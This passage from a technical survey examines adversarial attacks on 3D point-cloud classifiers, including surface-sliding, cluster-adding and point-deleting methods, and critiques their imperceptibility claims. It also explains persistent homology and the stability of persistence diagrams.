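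A variant of GeoA3 adds the uniformity measure and normal projection. After each gradient step, normal projection finds the original point closest to each moved point and keeps only the part of the displacement between them that lies along the surface normal. The surface can then only bulge out or sink in. Wen and colleagues wanted the attack to change the surface itself, so that it might still work on new points sampled from the changed surface.

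Liu and Hu replace the distance terms with filters on their graph of neighbouring points. The filters use an operator T that averages a point's coordinates with those of its 10 nearest neighbours. Applying T repeatedly makes the cloud smoother, and the difference between a less smooth and a smoother version,

Ψₘ = T^(2^(m−1)) − T^(2^m),

isolates detail of one size. The penalty is the squared change in this detail, over 10 sizes and up to four rounds of filtering. Lifting a whole tabletop changes it hardly at all, while the checkerboard changes the finest detail a lot. Using more sizes helped: going from 2 to 10 cut the Chamfer distance on PointNet from 0.0048 to 0.0001, with every attack still successful.

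### Moving along the surface: SI-Adv

Normal projection keeps the part of each displacement that points out of the surface. SI-Adv, the attack by Huang and colleagues, keeps only the other part. For each point it does the following:

1. It estimates the normal from the nearest neighbours.
2. It rotates the coordinates so that the third axis lies along the normal.
3. It sets the third component of the gradient to zero and takes a step, so the point slides within its tangent plane.
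4. It rotates back, enforces the budget and estimates the normal again for the next step.

Points moved sideways on a flat surface stay on the object and only their spacing changes, but on a curved surface a straight step takes them off it. A sideways step of 0.02 takes a point 0.0004 off a vase of radius 0.5, but 0.008 off a chair leg of radius 0.02. At the rim of a table, a point can slide out into the air. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly where curvature is large, partly because the estimated normals are unreliable at edges and corners. They suggest taking more, smaller steps.

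In untargeted tests with 50 steps and a budget of 0.16, SI-Adv succeeded on 99.8% of ModelNet40 shapes against PointNet and 99.9% against DGCNN. Compared with the attack by Xiang and colleagues, it cut the Chamfer distance on PointNet from 0.00033 to 0.00022, but the Hausdorff distance barely changed (0.0211 to 0.0204). On DGCNN, the Hausdorff distance fell by about half, from 0.025 to 0.013. These distances are measured to the original points, not to the surface, so they do not show how much of the remaining movement was harmless sliding along the surface.

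### Hiding the deformation in complex regions: HiT-ADV

Lou and colleagues argue that people know what a smooth surface should look like, but have no firm expectation of the exact shape of a complicated one. Their attack, HiT-ADV, therefore scores points on how much the curvature varies around them and how much they matter to the classification. It adds the two scores, picks the best point in each of several regions, and keeps the highest-scoring of these as centres.

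The attack then optimises a shift δᵢ for each centre instead of a shift for each point. Every point moves by a weighted average of these shifts:

p′ = p + Σᵢ wᵢ δᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ, with wᵢ = exp( −‖cᵢ − p‖² / 2σᵢ² )

where cᵢ is the position of centre i and σᵢ sets how widely its influence spreads. Neighbouring points have similar weights, so they move together and no outliers arise. A further penalty favours narrow σ in complex areas and wide σ in smooth ones.

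The formula does not quite match its name, because dividing by the sum of the weights moves even points far from every centre by a full average of the shifts. With a single centre, the entire object would move as a block. Smooth regions therefore move too, though they may keep their shape. Adversarial sinks, an earlier attack by Liu and colleagues, pulls points towards 30 moving centres without that division, so the pull fades with distance. It succeeded on 99.9% of shapes against PointNet, but Liu and colleagues describe its deformations as noticeable.

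HiT-ADV succeeded on every shape in ModelNet40 and ShapeNet Part, against both PointNet and DGCNN. Lou and colleagues also ran nine other attacks, and these are the results for five of the ten on PointNet and ModelNet40:

| Attack | Success rate | CSD | Uniformity | Distance to neighbours (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-Adv (Xiang and colleagues) | 100% | 0.95 | 0.297 | 0.74 |
| GeoA3 | 100% | 1.71 | 0.292 | 0.72 |
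| SI-Adv | 99.3% | 1.46 | 0.306 | 1.60 |
| Eps-iso (described below) | 97.2% | 2.25 | 0.305 | 0.79 |
| HiT-ADV | 100% | 0.47 | 0.288 | 0.74 |

HiT-ADV has a large advantage only in CSD, which uses the same quantity that HiT-ADV uses to choose its centres and set σ. Without the penalty on σ, its CSD nearly doubles to 0.88. On the other two measures, which do not involve curvature, HiT-ADV performs about as well as GeoA3 and 3D-Adv.

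### Preserving lengths: Eps-iso

Eps-iso changes the mesh from which the points are sampled. In *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022) move the corners of the mesh's triangles without changing which corners are connected, then sample 1,024 points from the result. They try to keep the new surface nearly isometric to the old one, meaning that any curve drawn on it keeps nearly the same length, as when a sheet of paper bends without stretching.

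Lengths are awkward to optimise directly, so the attack penalises changes in Gaussian curvature. At a corner v of the mesh, this is

K(v) = (2π − sum of the triangle angles that meet at v) / (area around v)

The angles around a point on a flat surface add up to a full turn, so K is 0. At the corner of a cube they add up to three quarters of a turn, so K is positive. The penalty is the average squared change in K. Two other penalties keep the surface smooth and make it less likely to pass through itself.

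Miao and colleagues state a theorem that two surfaces are "ε-isometric" if their Gaussian curvatures differ by less than ε everywhere. This does not guarantee that lengths stay nearly the same, because their definition lets lengths change by a factor of up to 1 + nε, where n can be any constant. For example, a flat sheet stretched to twice its length still has zero curvature everywhere, so it is ε-isometric to the original. Even a true isometry can make a surface look very different, as when a flat sheet is rolled into a tube.

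The attacks were targeted and covered all the ModelNet40 test shapes that the networks classified correctly. Eps-iso succeeded on 98.5% of them against PointNet, 99.6% against PointNet++ and 84.2% against DGCNN. An earlier mesh attack succeeded on 88.1%, 94.8% and 66.8%, and changed Gaussian curvature roughly six to twelve times as much. Here too, Eps-iso does best on the quantity it optimises, Gaussian curvature. Miao and colleagues describe the results as smooth and natural, but Lou and colleagues, who ran Eps-iso themselves, report that it still left outliers and blurred surface details.

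### Constraining positions within small cells

Some attacks represent the whole surface as a flat sheet. Tang, Wu and colleagues, in *Deep Manifold Attack on Point Clouds via Parameter Plane Stretching*, train a network to fold a flat grid of 45 × 45 points into the shape of the object. The attack stretches the grid with 16 control points, and the network folds the stretched grid into a new object. On ModelNet40, the attack succeeded on 93.8% of shapes against PointNet and 97.5% against DGCNN. A single sheet has no holes, so it suits a skateboard better than a chair with an open back.

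*Imperceptible 3D Point Cloud Attacks on Lattice-based Barycentric Coordinates* (Tang, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to work with small pieces. Its attack divides the space around the object into tetrahedra (pyramids with four triangular faces). It splits the top third of these cells, ranked by a combined score for curvature and point density, and adjusts the corners so that points sit more evenly inside. Each point then has four barycentric coordinates, the weights that express it as an average of its cell's corners. The attack penalises any change in these weights.

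The constraint penalizes ordinary movement, with a strength that varies from place to place, although they present it as a way to preserve the surface as a two-dimensional object. As long as the corners stay fixed, the change in the weights is proportional to the displacement, and larger in smaller cells. If a bead slides 0.01 along a rod 0.1 long, its weights change by 0.1, and on a rod half as long they change by 0.2. The penalty is therefore strongest where cells are small, which is where the surface is curved or the points are dense.

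HiT-ADV does the opposite and directs its changes to regions of varying curvature. Both papers claim that their choice makes attacks harder to see and support it with better scores on distortion measures.

Adding the lattice constraint to a simple gradient attack on PointNet reduced the L2 norm from 0.79 to 0.25 and the Hausdorff distance from 0.056 to 0.0036, with a 100% success rate. An older constraint, which maps the whole cloud onto a sphere or plane, gave a slightly higher L2 norm (0.26) but a lower Hausdorff distance (0.0021). The lattice constraint had a clearer advantage on curvature.

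### Comparing results across papers

The original figures for PointNet on ModelNet40 look easy to rank:

| Attack | Goal | Limit on movement | Success rate | Reported distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoA3 | targeted | penalty | 100% | regularity 0.097 |
| SI-Adv | untargeted | budget of 0.16 | 99.8% | Chamfer 0.00022, Hausdorff 0.020 |
| HiT-ADV | untargeted | penalty | 100% | CSD 0.47 |
| Eps-iso | targeted | penalty | 98.5% | Chamfer 0.0031, Gaussian curvature 0.0004 |
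| Filters (Liu and Hu) | targeted | penalty | 100% | Chamfer 0.0001, Hausdorff 0.0046 |
| Lattice with gradient attack | untargeted | penalty | 100% | Chamfer 0.00007, Hausdorff 0.0036 |

But the conditions differ too much for a ranking. Targeted attacks need more movement than untargeted ones. Scale matters too, since halving an object's size halves every length and quarters the squared Chamfer distance. Wen and colleagues scale shapes to a ball of radius 1. Huang and colleagues say they use a unit cube and credit this to Qi and colleagues, who in fact used a sphere. Liu, Yu and Su leave out the squares in the Chamfer distance and measure it in only one direction.

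Reported Hausdorff distances vary even for the same attack. For SI-Adv on DGCNN, the distance is 0.013 in the original paper, 0.017 according to Tang, Du and colleagues, and 0.005 according to Liu and Hu.

Even without an attack, two independent random samples of 1,024 points from the same surface, with an area of 4, have an expected squared Chamfer distance of about 0.0025, more than ten times the figure for SI-Adv. Eps-iso samples new points from the altered mesh, so much of its 0.0031 may come from the resampling rather than the deformation. A cloud with a low Chamfer distance can also still look altered, as the floating point above the table showed.

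### What human viewers noticed

According to Wen and colleagues, small changes are easier to see in point clouds than in images because point clouds lack the texture and shading that hide faint noise in a photograph. People therefore judge the shape mostly from depth and outline, so a few points outside the outline stand out.

They also ran a study with 128 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In each of 1,500 trials, a participant saw pictures of an original cloud and two attacked versions, one made by GeoA3 and one by the method of Xiang and colleagues, in random order. Both versions fooled PointNet. Each participant could complete at most 30 trials. Asked which version looked more like the original, participants picked the GeoA3 version in 82.06% of trials.

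This is good evidence that GeoA3's clouds look closer to the original than the older attack's do, but it doesn't show that people overlook the changes. Participants saw the original and had to pick one of two altered clouds, so someone who found both obviously damaged would still have voted. A direct test would show attacked and untouched clouds one at a time and ask whether each had been altered. If the attack were invisible, people would call attacked clouds altered no more often than untouched ones.

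The study also casts doubt on CSD. In Lou and colleagues' tests on PointNet, CSD was 0.95 for Xiang and colleagues' attack and 1.71 for GeoA3, which implies that the older attack is much less visible. But the participants preferred GeoA3 by more than four to one. The comparison is not exact, because the two papers used different settings and Lou and colleagues ran untargeted attacks. Still, a stand-in for human vision should agree with a preference this strong.

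Lou and colleagues call their idea about complex regions an intuition. Tang, Wu and colleagues suggest that people would assume something had pressed on a deformed cap, or that someone had put a cloth over a deformed table. Neither paper tests its idea on viewers. For most of these attacks, the claim that people will not notice the changes is based on distance measures and a selection of pictures.

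### What happens to loops and cavities

Wen and colleagues mention that people would notice "possibly topological changes" if a cloud strayed too far from the original. But none of the constraints has a term for loops or cavities, and none guarantees that the attack preserves them.

A tight limit on displacement protects large openings but may not protect narrow ones. If no point moves more than 0.01, an opening 0.3 wide in a mug's handle stays open. But two flat slats in the back of a chair might be only 0.05 apart. If each slat moves 0.01 towards the other, the gap shrinks to 0.03. If points less than 0.04 apart count as joined, the slats are now joined and the long opening between them has closed.

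This change passes nearly every test above. No point moves more than 0.01. The slats stay flat, so their curvature does not change. They move within the plane of the chair back, which SI-Adv allows. The lattice penalty is the same whether a slat moves towards its neighbour or away from it. A viewer might well miss the change too.

Sliding can also create a hole in the point cloud where the object has none. If points on a solid tabletop move away from one spot, they leave a bare patch, and the points around it form a loop at small scales.

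Eps-iso comes closest to guaranteeing that topology is preserved, because it never adds, removes or reconnects triangles. The surface keeps its loops and cavities as long as it doesn't pass through itself, which the penalties discourage but don't rule out. The sampled point cloud can change topology even when the mesh does not. If a flat sheet rolls up until its opposite edges almost touch, the mesh still has no loop, but points sampled from it form a tube. The folded grid of Tang, Wu and colleagues can only imitate a handle by bringing parts of a sheet close together, so the reconstruction may already differ in topology from the original shape before the attack begins.

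SI-Adv provides the most direct evidence of what the networks use. It mostly slides points along the surface, yet PointNet and DGCNN mislabelled almost every shape after the attack. The object's own loops and cavities are unlikely to have changed much, which suggests that rearranging points on nearly the same surface is enough to change the label. But the networks receive only the points, and sliding them changes both their spacing and the cloud's small-scale loops, so these results cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

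## Attacks that add or remove points

Moving a point changes a cloud in two places, where the point was and where it ends up. Attacks that only add or only delete points make just one of these changes, which makes it easier to work out what a network responded to. In PointNet (leaving aside its alignment networks), adding a point can raise a feature's maximum value but never lower it, and deleting a point can only lower that maximum or leave it unchanged.

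Adding points seems to be the stronger attack, probably because a new point can go anywhere, while deleting a point lowers a maximum only to the next-highest value. *APC* (2026), a paper on defences, tested both attacks on real scans from ScanObjectNN. Adding 100 points cut accuracy to 0% for PointNet and 4.4% for DGCNN. Deleting 200 points cut accuracy only to 47.1% and 68.6%.

### Scattered points

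The freedom to put points anywhere also makes the search very large. Xiang and colleagues narrow it with a method they call "initialize-and-shift":

1. Place extra points at the positions of critical points.
2. Move the extra points with the penalty method, using the Chamfer or Hausdorff distance as the penalty. The object's own points stay where they are.
3. Discard any extra points that have hardly moved. In the experiments, a point counted as added if it ended up more than 0.01 from the object.

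The critical points come from "the target". For scattered points, this probably means the object under attack, because the paper describes the extra points as starting on existing ones. Copying an existing point leaves every maximum unchanged, so the search starts from a cloud for which PointNet gives the same output as for the original. For the clusters described below, the critical points come from objects of the target class, such as real chairs if the attacker wants the label "chair".

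All 2,250 targeted attacks on PointNet succeeded with either the Hausdorff or the Chamfer distance as the penalty. The attacks added an average of 88 points with the Hausdorff distance and 51 with the Chamfer distance, but the Chamfer attacks left more obvious outliers.

Adding random points can also greatly reduce accuracy. In *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions*, Ren, Pan and Liu (2022) scattered 10 to 50 points inside the unit sphere around each ModelNet40 object. PointNet's accuracy fell from 90.7% to an average of 12.1%. DGCNN's fell from 92.6% to 70.5%, and PointNet++'s from 93.0% to 81.9%.

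Most of these stray points lie away from the surface, so each is a separate component. PointNet did far worse than DGCNN and PointNet++, even though only the latter two compare neighbouring points and could tell that a point is isolated. This is evidence against the idea that the networks failed because they detected extra components. More likely, a point in an unusual position exceeds the maximum for many features at once. Ren and colleagues also explain the robustness of PointNet++ geometrically: it looks for neighbours only within a fixed radius, and a stray point rarely falls inside it.

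### Clusters and small objects

Xiang and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which the attacker may add only one, two or three compact clusters of points. To place the clusters, they take eight random objects from the target class and keep the 32 critical points of each that supply the maximum for the most features. A clustering algorithm groups the points that lie close together and discards the rest. The largest groups, adjusted to 32 points each, are the starting clusters. The attack then moves their points, penalizing the width of each cluster and, less heavily, its distance from the object.

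Another version of the attack adds airplanes of 64 points each, scaled to three tenths of normal size. The penalty keeps each airplane close to its original shape. Xiang and colleagues chose airplanes to imitate small drones hovering around the object.

| Number of added shapes | Success with clusters | Average width of a cluster | Success with airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.8% | 0.54 | 54.6% |
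| 2 | 98.2% | 0.31 | 93.8% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.18 | 97.3% |

The clusters lie away from the object. If the reported distances are averages of squared distances, as the paper defines them, a typical added point is about 0.4 from the object when there are three clusters. Most clusters are therefore probably separate components. PointNet may respond to these extra pieces, but their separation from the object is not enough to show that it does.

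The targeted success rate is evidence against a topological explanation. Adding three clusters nearly always worked, whichever of the nine wrong classes the attack aimed for. PointNet can label the same bottle a chair, a toilet or an airplane, depending on where the clusters are and how their points are arranged. If the clusters don't touch the bottle, all these clouds have much the same topology, a bottle plus three separate pieces, so topology can't determine which wrong label PointNet gives. The change in topology might still help stop PointNet from labeling the cloud a bottle. Comparing detached clusters with clusters of the same size that touch the bottle could test this.

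### Removing influential points

Gradient methods can't delete a point directly, because a point is either in the cloud or not. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) approximate deletion in *PointCloud Saliency Maps* by moving the point to the centre of the cloud. The centre is in the same position for every cloud, so a point there should carry almost no information about the class. To test the approximation, they deleted 100 points from a shape and separately moved the same 100 points to the centre. Over thousands of such pairs, PointNet gave both clouds the same label more than 95% of the time.

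The saliency score estimates how much a point contributes to the correct label:

s = −(∂L/∂r) × r²

Here r is the point's distance from the centre and L is the classification loss. The score is positive if pulling the point inwards would raise the loss. Suppose the loss rises by 0.5 per unit of distance moved inwards. A point at r = 0.8 then scores 0.32, and a point at r = 0.2 scores 0.02. One factor of r makes sense because an outer point has further to travel to the centre. The second comes from a rescaling of distance that Zheng and colleagues introduce for flexibility, and it favours outer points even more.

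The attack deletes the five points with the highest scores, recalculates the scores for the remaining points and repeats. Recalculating helps because, after a critical point is deleted, a neighbouring point may supply nearly the same maximum.

These are the accuracies on ModelNet40 after the removal of 200 of the 1,024 points:

| Network | Random points | Points that supply the most maxima | Points with the highest saliency |
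|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.7% | 58.1% | 44.3% |
| PointNet++ | 88–90% | does not apply | 58.5% |
| DGCNN | 89–91% | does not apply | 64.2% |

With 600 points gone, PointNet's accuracy was still above 80% if the choice was random, but almost zero if it followed saliency.

Naderi and Bajić describe removal attacks that need less knowledge of the network. One tests critical points in random order and deletes those whose removal makes a wrong label more likely. Another chooses points by combining fourteen features of the point cloud, without using the network at all.

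Some of the damaged shapes in Zheng and colleagues' tests are not really adversarial examples, because a network that gives them new labels is arguably right. The deleted points always formed clusters, often whole parts such as the base of a lamp, and people also mistook several of the resulting shapes for other objects.

To lower a maximum by much, an attacker has to delete all the points that nearly reach it, and these are often neighbours. Deleting influential points therefore tends to leave gaps in the cloud, even when the attack is not designed to change its topology.

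### Opening holes on purpose: TD-Net

*Td-Net*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, presents the Topology Destruction Network (TD-Net), which attacks classifiers by making holes in the surface of a point cloud. An encoder based on PointNet extracts geometric information from the cloud and produces an adjacency matrix, a table of which points are neighbours. A decoder then selects a point and drops it together with its neighbours. According to the abstract, which gives no figures, TD-Net reduced accuracy on ModelNet40 more than existing attacks did. Nampoothiry and colleagues call their 2026 attack the first topology-driven one, although TD-Net had a similar aim about five years earlier.

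A hole of this kind changes the topology in the mathematical sense if it is wider than the distance at which points are joined. In a flat sheet of points, it creates a loop. On a closed surface such as a sphere, the first hole opens the cavity without adding a loop, and each further hole adds one loop.

The abstract doesn't mention a control that deletes the same number of influential points without leaving a hole. Without one, the result can't show that topology matters, because dropping a point with all its neighbours also removes critical points and the points that would have replaced them. The errors could come from the lost topology or the lost critical points.

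Because PointNet uses max pooling, a hole in the point cloud, however wide, can affect the output only through the critical points it removes. This is not guaranteed for DGCNN, because deleting any point changes the neighbour lists of the points around it.

The attack in *PD-Net* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) also learns which points to drop, but without the stated aim of opening holes. It could be compared with TD-Net at equal numbers of dropped points, though the two might drop points of different importance. A better control would compare cutting a patch from the middle of a tabletop, which creates a loop, with cutting an equally large patch from its edge, which doesn't. Both cuts remove whole neighbourhoods, and the experimenter could choose patches with similar total saliency.

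Ren and colleagues provide a rougher comparison, with random deletions. They thinned some clouds evenly and cut between one and eight gaps in others:

| Network | Undamaged | Thinned (256 to 768 points deleted) | With gaps (100 to 500 points deleted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 90.7% | 87.6% | 77.8% |
| PointNet++ | 93.0% | 84.1% | 62.7% |
| DGCNN | 92.6% | 75.2% | 79.3% |
| PCT | 93.0% | 86.9% | 79.3% |

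Gaps did more harm than thinning to every network except DGCNN, even though they removed fewer points. This would be expected if holes matter, but a gap can also remove a whole chair leg, while thinning leaves the leg's outline. Gaps may also split a shape into disconnected pieces, as *EPiC* (2023) points out, whereas thinning changes the density.

The difference between PointNet++ and DGCNN is more informative, because both received the same kinds of gaps. Ren and colleagues attribute it to how each network finds neighbours. Around a gap, PointNet++ finds fewer points within its fixed search radius, while DGCNN takes the next nearest ones. This explanation concerns point spacing and doesn't require either network to detect a hole.

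### Changing a few points, or only one

*Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds* (Kim, Hua and colleagues, 2020) introduces the "minimal attack", which moves about 36 points when attacking PointNet. The attack gives every point a switch with a value between 0 and 1, and penalises both the sum of the switches and the distance between the original and altered clouds. At the end, only points whose switch is above zero may move. To add points instead, the attack duplicates randomly chosen points of the object and gives switches only to the duplicates.

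With 38 added points, the attack succeeded against PointNet on 89.0% of ModelNet40 shapes and 90.4% of real scans. Other networks were harder to fool by moving points. The attack moved 59 points to reach a success rate of 88.8% against PointNet++, and 107 points to reach only 62.2% against DGCNN. Kim and colleagues also found that about half of the points the attack moved on PointNet were critical, and about 80% were critical or very close to a critical point, even though the search starts from a random selection.

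In *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, Tan and Kotthaus move only one point, the minimum for this approach. They choose it with integrated gradients, a method that estimates each point's contribution by adding up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the actual cloud. They then move the point by gradient descent, adding random noise when the search stalls. The attack is untargeted and does not penalize distance.

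| Network | Success rate | Average Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 98.7% | 0.85 |
| PointNet++ | 99.1% | 16.1 |
| DGCNN | 90.9% | 1.7 |
| PointMLP (a more accurate later network) | 52.9% | 1.9 |

Each object's coordinates run from −1 to 1, so on PointNet++ the point typically ends up about eight object widths away. Tan and Kotthaus consider the displacement on PointNet acceptable, but a viewer would easily notice a point that far from the object, and a defence that removes outliers would probably catch it.

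These errors are hard to reconcile with most topological explanations. The change is small, as in SCP, the sparse attack that can fool PointNet with two points, so it would rarely break a loop. A point that ends up far outside the object also can't fill a hole.

However, the outlier is a new component. Points on the surface usually join their neighbours at a distance of a few hundredths, while a point 0.85 from its nearest neighbour stays separate until the joining distance reaches 0.85. By that measure, the one-point attack changes the topology drastically, and one could argue that PointNet responded to the extra component.

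An experiment with different kinds of pooling makes this unlikely. Tan and Kotthaus replaced PointNet's maximum with an average, a sum or a median, and attacked each version again. The success rate fell from 98.7% to 44.8%, 16.7% and 0.9% respectively. A distant outlier adds a component to the cloud in every version, but it affects an average much less than a maximum, and a median hardly at all. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the attack searched for a new position each time and the new versions were less accurate on clean shapes (83.8%, 76.7% and 74.5% respectively, against 87.1% for the original).

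The success rate also depends on the target label. When Tan and Kotthaus targeted the label PointNet ranked second, moving one point worked 58.5% of the time. The rate was 20.9% for a random wrong label and 6.3% for the least likely label. A more direct test would keep the outlier at the same distance from the object but put it in a random direction. The cloud would still have its extra component, so if PointNet usually classified it correctly again, the outlier's position must have caused the error.

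## How persistent homology measures holes in a point cloud

The loops and cavities in a point cloud depend on the scale at which nearby points count as joined. In a point cloud of a mug, a scale smaller than the spacing between points leaves every point separate, while a scale larger than the opening of the handle fills the opening in. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012) warn in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes* that the right scale depends heavily on the shape and may be impossible to determine in practice. Persistent homology avoids the choice by tracking holes across all scales.

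### Growing balls

Each point is the centre of a ball whose radius r grows from zero. Two balls touch when r reaches half the distance between their centres, so a radius of 0.02 joins points that are 0.04 apart. The balls first merge into a thickened version of the surface and eventually into a blob without holes.

If the cloud fits inside a sphere of radius 1, as most clouds in this research do, all the holes are gone by r = 1. Every ball then contains the centre of the sphere, so the straight line from any place in the blob to the centre stays inside the blob, and no loop or cavity can remain.

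### Counting the holes at one radius

Homology counts holes by dimension: connected components in dimension 0, independent loops in dimension 1 and enclosed cavities in dimension 2. A circle has one component, one loop and no cavity. The surface of an inner tube has one component, one cavity and two loops, one running along the tube and one around it.

To count the holes, a computer replaces the balls with an alpha complex, a collection of points, edges, triangles and tetrahedra. It starts from the Delaunay triangulation, which fills the space between the points with tetrahedra so that the sphere through each tetrahedron's corners contains no other point. The alpha complex at radius r keeps a piece of this triangulation if the balls around its corners all meet after each ball is trimmed to the region closer to its own centre than to any other point. This complex has the same holes as the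 union of balls, a result that *The Flood Complex* (2025) states formally.

A loop is a closed chain of edges. It counts as a hole unless it is the border of some set of triangles in the complex, and two loops count as the same hole if together they form such a border. One dimension up, a closed surface of triangles counts as a cavity until tetrahedra fill it.

Nampoothiry and colleagues use the alpha complex in all three dimensions for their attack on the airplane. Their printed definition mistakenly admits an edge only if the smallest ball through its two ends contains no other point. Taken literally, this admits some obtuse triangles without their longest side. In the standard definition, that side is added together with the triangle, and their software presumably does the same.

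### Births and deaths in a hexagon

Take six points at the corners of a regular hexagon with side 1. Each corner is also 1 away from the centre.

When the radius r is below 0.5, the six balls are separate. At r = 0.5 neighbouring balls touch and form one ring-shaped component, so a loop is born. The ring thickens until r = 1, when all six balls reach the centre and the loop dies. The loop's persistence is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

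The persistence diagram is the list of all such pairs of birth and death:

| Dimension | Birth | Death | Number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (components) | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0 (components) | 0 | never | 1 |
| 1 (loops) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 (cavities) | – | – | 0 |

People usually draw the diagram as a scatter plot, with birth on the horizontal axis and death on the vertical. Short-lived features lie close to the diagonal, where birth equals death.

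Every component is born at 0, and one never dies. *Skeletonisation Algorithms with Theoretical Guarantees for Unorganised Point Clouds* (2019) explains that the others die at half the edge lengths of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that links all the points. For a cloud from a single solid object, dimension 0 therefore mostly records a geometric property, the spacing between neighbouring points.

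Diagrams in the other dimensions also reflect geometry. Doubling the size of the hexagon moves its loop from (0.5, 1) to (1, 2) without changing its topology. In *On the Effectiveness of Persistent Homology*, Turkeš, Montúfar and Otter (2022) use diagrams to estimate curvature. They took disks on surfaces of different curvature and drew 500 points from each disk. Every disk is a single piece with no loops or cavities, but the diagrams differed enough to predict the curvature.

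Diagrams also depend on the type of complex. *Learning Significant Persistent Homology Features for 3D Shape Understanding* (Kudeshia and Poovvancheri, 2026) used the Vietoris–Rips complex to compute loops and cavities for the ModelNet40 and ShapeNet shapes, at 1,024 points each, which took more than 860 hours. This complex fills in a triangle as soon as its three corners are all within a chosen distance of each other. On the hexagon, it fills in the loop at a distance of 1.73, equivalent to a radius of 0.87 instead of 1. It then produces a cavity that lasts until a distance of 2, even though the points lie flat, because every pair of corners is joined except the three opposite pairs, and the eight resulting triangles form the hollow surface of an octahedron. The alpha complex has no such cavity.

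### Gaps in a sphere

Suppose points densely cover a sphere of radius 1, except for one round gap of radius g. While r is below g, the balls form a shell with a hole and enclose no cavity. At about r = g, the balls around the rim meet in the middle of the gap and seal it, so the cavity is born. It dies at r = 1, when the balls reach the centre of the sphere, so its persistence is about 1 − g.

A second gap turns the shell into a kind of tube, with a loop running around it between the gaps. The loop lasts until the smaller gap closes, because it can then shrink to a point across the patch that fills the gap. The cavity appears only once the larger gap has closed too.

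| Radii of the gaps | Deaths of the long-lived loops | Life of the cavity |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 to 1 |
| 0.4 | – | 0.4 to 1 |
| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 to 1 |
| 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.4 to 1 |

Real clouds are sparser. A rough calculation suggests that the widest gap among 1,024 random points on this sphere typically has a radius of about 0.2, so the cavity is born at about 0.2 even without an attack. An attacker who deletes points delays the birth only by making a gap wider than that. The smaller chance gaps produce hundreds of short-lived loops, although a sphere has no loops. For this reason, Turkeš and colleagues advise against describing a shape by the number of features in its diagram.

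### How far births and deaths can move

An attack that moves points shifts the births and deaths in the diagram by a limited amount. Suppose the Hausdorff distance between the original cloud P and the changed cloud P′ is at most ε, meaning that every point of each cloud is within ε of some point of the other. Then each ball of radius r around a point of either cloud fits inside a ball of radius r + ε around a point of the other.

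A loop in P that is born at b and dies at d lies inside the balls of P at radius b, so it also lies inside the balls of P′ at radius b + ε. If the balls of P′ filled the loop at some radius s, the balls of P would fill it by radius s + ε, so s cannot be less than d − ε. Therefore, if b + ε < d − ε, P′ must have a loop that lasts at least from b + ε to d − ε.

The bottleneck stability theorem covers all the features of a diagram at once. Cohen-Steiner, Edelsbrunner and Harer (2005), in *Stability of Persistence Diagrams*, proved a general version for functions, which for point clouds becomes

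d_B( D(P), D(P′) ) ≤ d_H( P, P′ )

where d_H is the Hausdorff distance and d_B the bottleneck distance between the two diagrams. To compute d_B, pair each feature in one diagram with a feature in the other, or with the diagonal if it has no counterpart. A pair costs the change in birth or the change in death, whichever is larger. Pairing a feature with the diagonal costs half its persistence. The bottleneck distance is the cost of the most expensive pair, for the pairing that makes this cost as low as possible.

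If no corner of the hexagon moves by more than 0.05, its loop is born somewhere between 0.45 and 0.55 and dies between 0.95 and 1.05. It still has a persistence of at least 0.4. Removing it costs 0.25, so the Hausdorff distance would have to be at least 0.25. (That is a minimum, and the theorem doesn't promise that a shift of 0.25 is enough.)

The theorem also applies to the earlier example of two chair slats 0.05 apart that each move 0.01 towards the other. At a fixed radius of 0.02, the slot between them appears to vanish. But if the points along the slats are dense, the death of the loop in the diagram only moves from about 0.025 to about 0.015, and the loop still exists at smaller radii. This shift of 0.01 is the most that the theorem allows.

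In general, an attack with a budget of ε can remove only features with a persistence of 2ε or less. At ε = 0.01, any feature with a persistence above 0.02 survives. At 0.16, the budget in several of the attacks described earlier, that threshold rises to 0.32. In a cloud that fits inside a sphere of radius 1, no loop or cavity has a persistence above 1, so none is guaranteed to survive a budget of 0.5 or more, such as the 0.55 that Nampoothiry and colleagues allow. An attack with a large budget may still leave the long-lived features intact, since it may use only a fraction of the budget.

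The theorem requires the Hausdorff distance in both directions. Attack papers often use the one-way version, which is zero for any attack that only deletes points, however wide a gap it opens.

Kudeshia and Poovvancheri use the theorem to separate real features from noise. They call a feature significant if its persistence exceeds a threshold δ, reasoning that moving the points by less than δ/2 cannot remove it. They count 15 of the 16 most persistent features of a TV stand in ModelNet40 as noise, and 10 of the 16 for a bookshelf. However, the δ/2 limit is too large for the Vietoris–Rips complex they use, where the scale is the distance between points. Two points that each move by ε can change that distance by 2ε. Chazal and colleagues include this factor of 2 in their bound and note that the bound is tight. With this factor, a significant feature is guaranteed to survive only if the points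 move by less than δ/4.

All of this compares one cloud with another, but Cohen-Steiner and colleagues give a condition for recovering the holes of the object itself from a cloud. Let s be the smallest amount of thickening that changes the object's holes. If the Hausdorff distance between the cloud and the surface is at most ε, and ε is less than s/4, then the features present at radius ε that persist to 3ε match the holes of the object (strictly, of a very slightly thickened copy).

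For the sphere, s is 1, so a random sample with a widest gap of 0.2 just meets the condition. For a mug whose handle has an opening 0.3 wide, s is at most 0.15, so every part of the surface has to be within 0.0375 of a sampled point. But 1,024 random points on a surface of area 4 typically leave a gap of radius about 0.11. The loop of the handle may well show up in the diagram, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

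### Outliers

A single stray point can make the guarantee useless, because the Hausdorff distance is a maximum. *RipsNet* (de Surrel, Hensel and colleagues, 2022) points out that moving one point can change a persistence diagram by a fixed amount, no matter how many points the cloud has.

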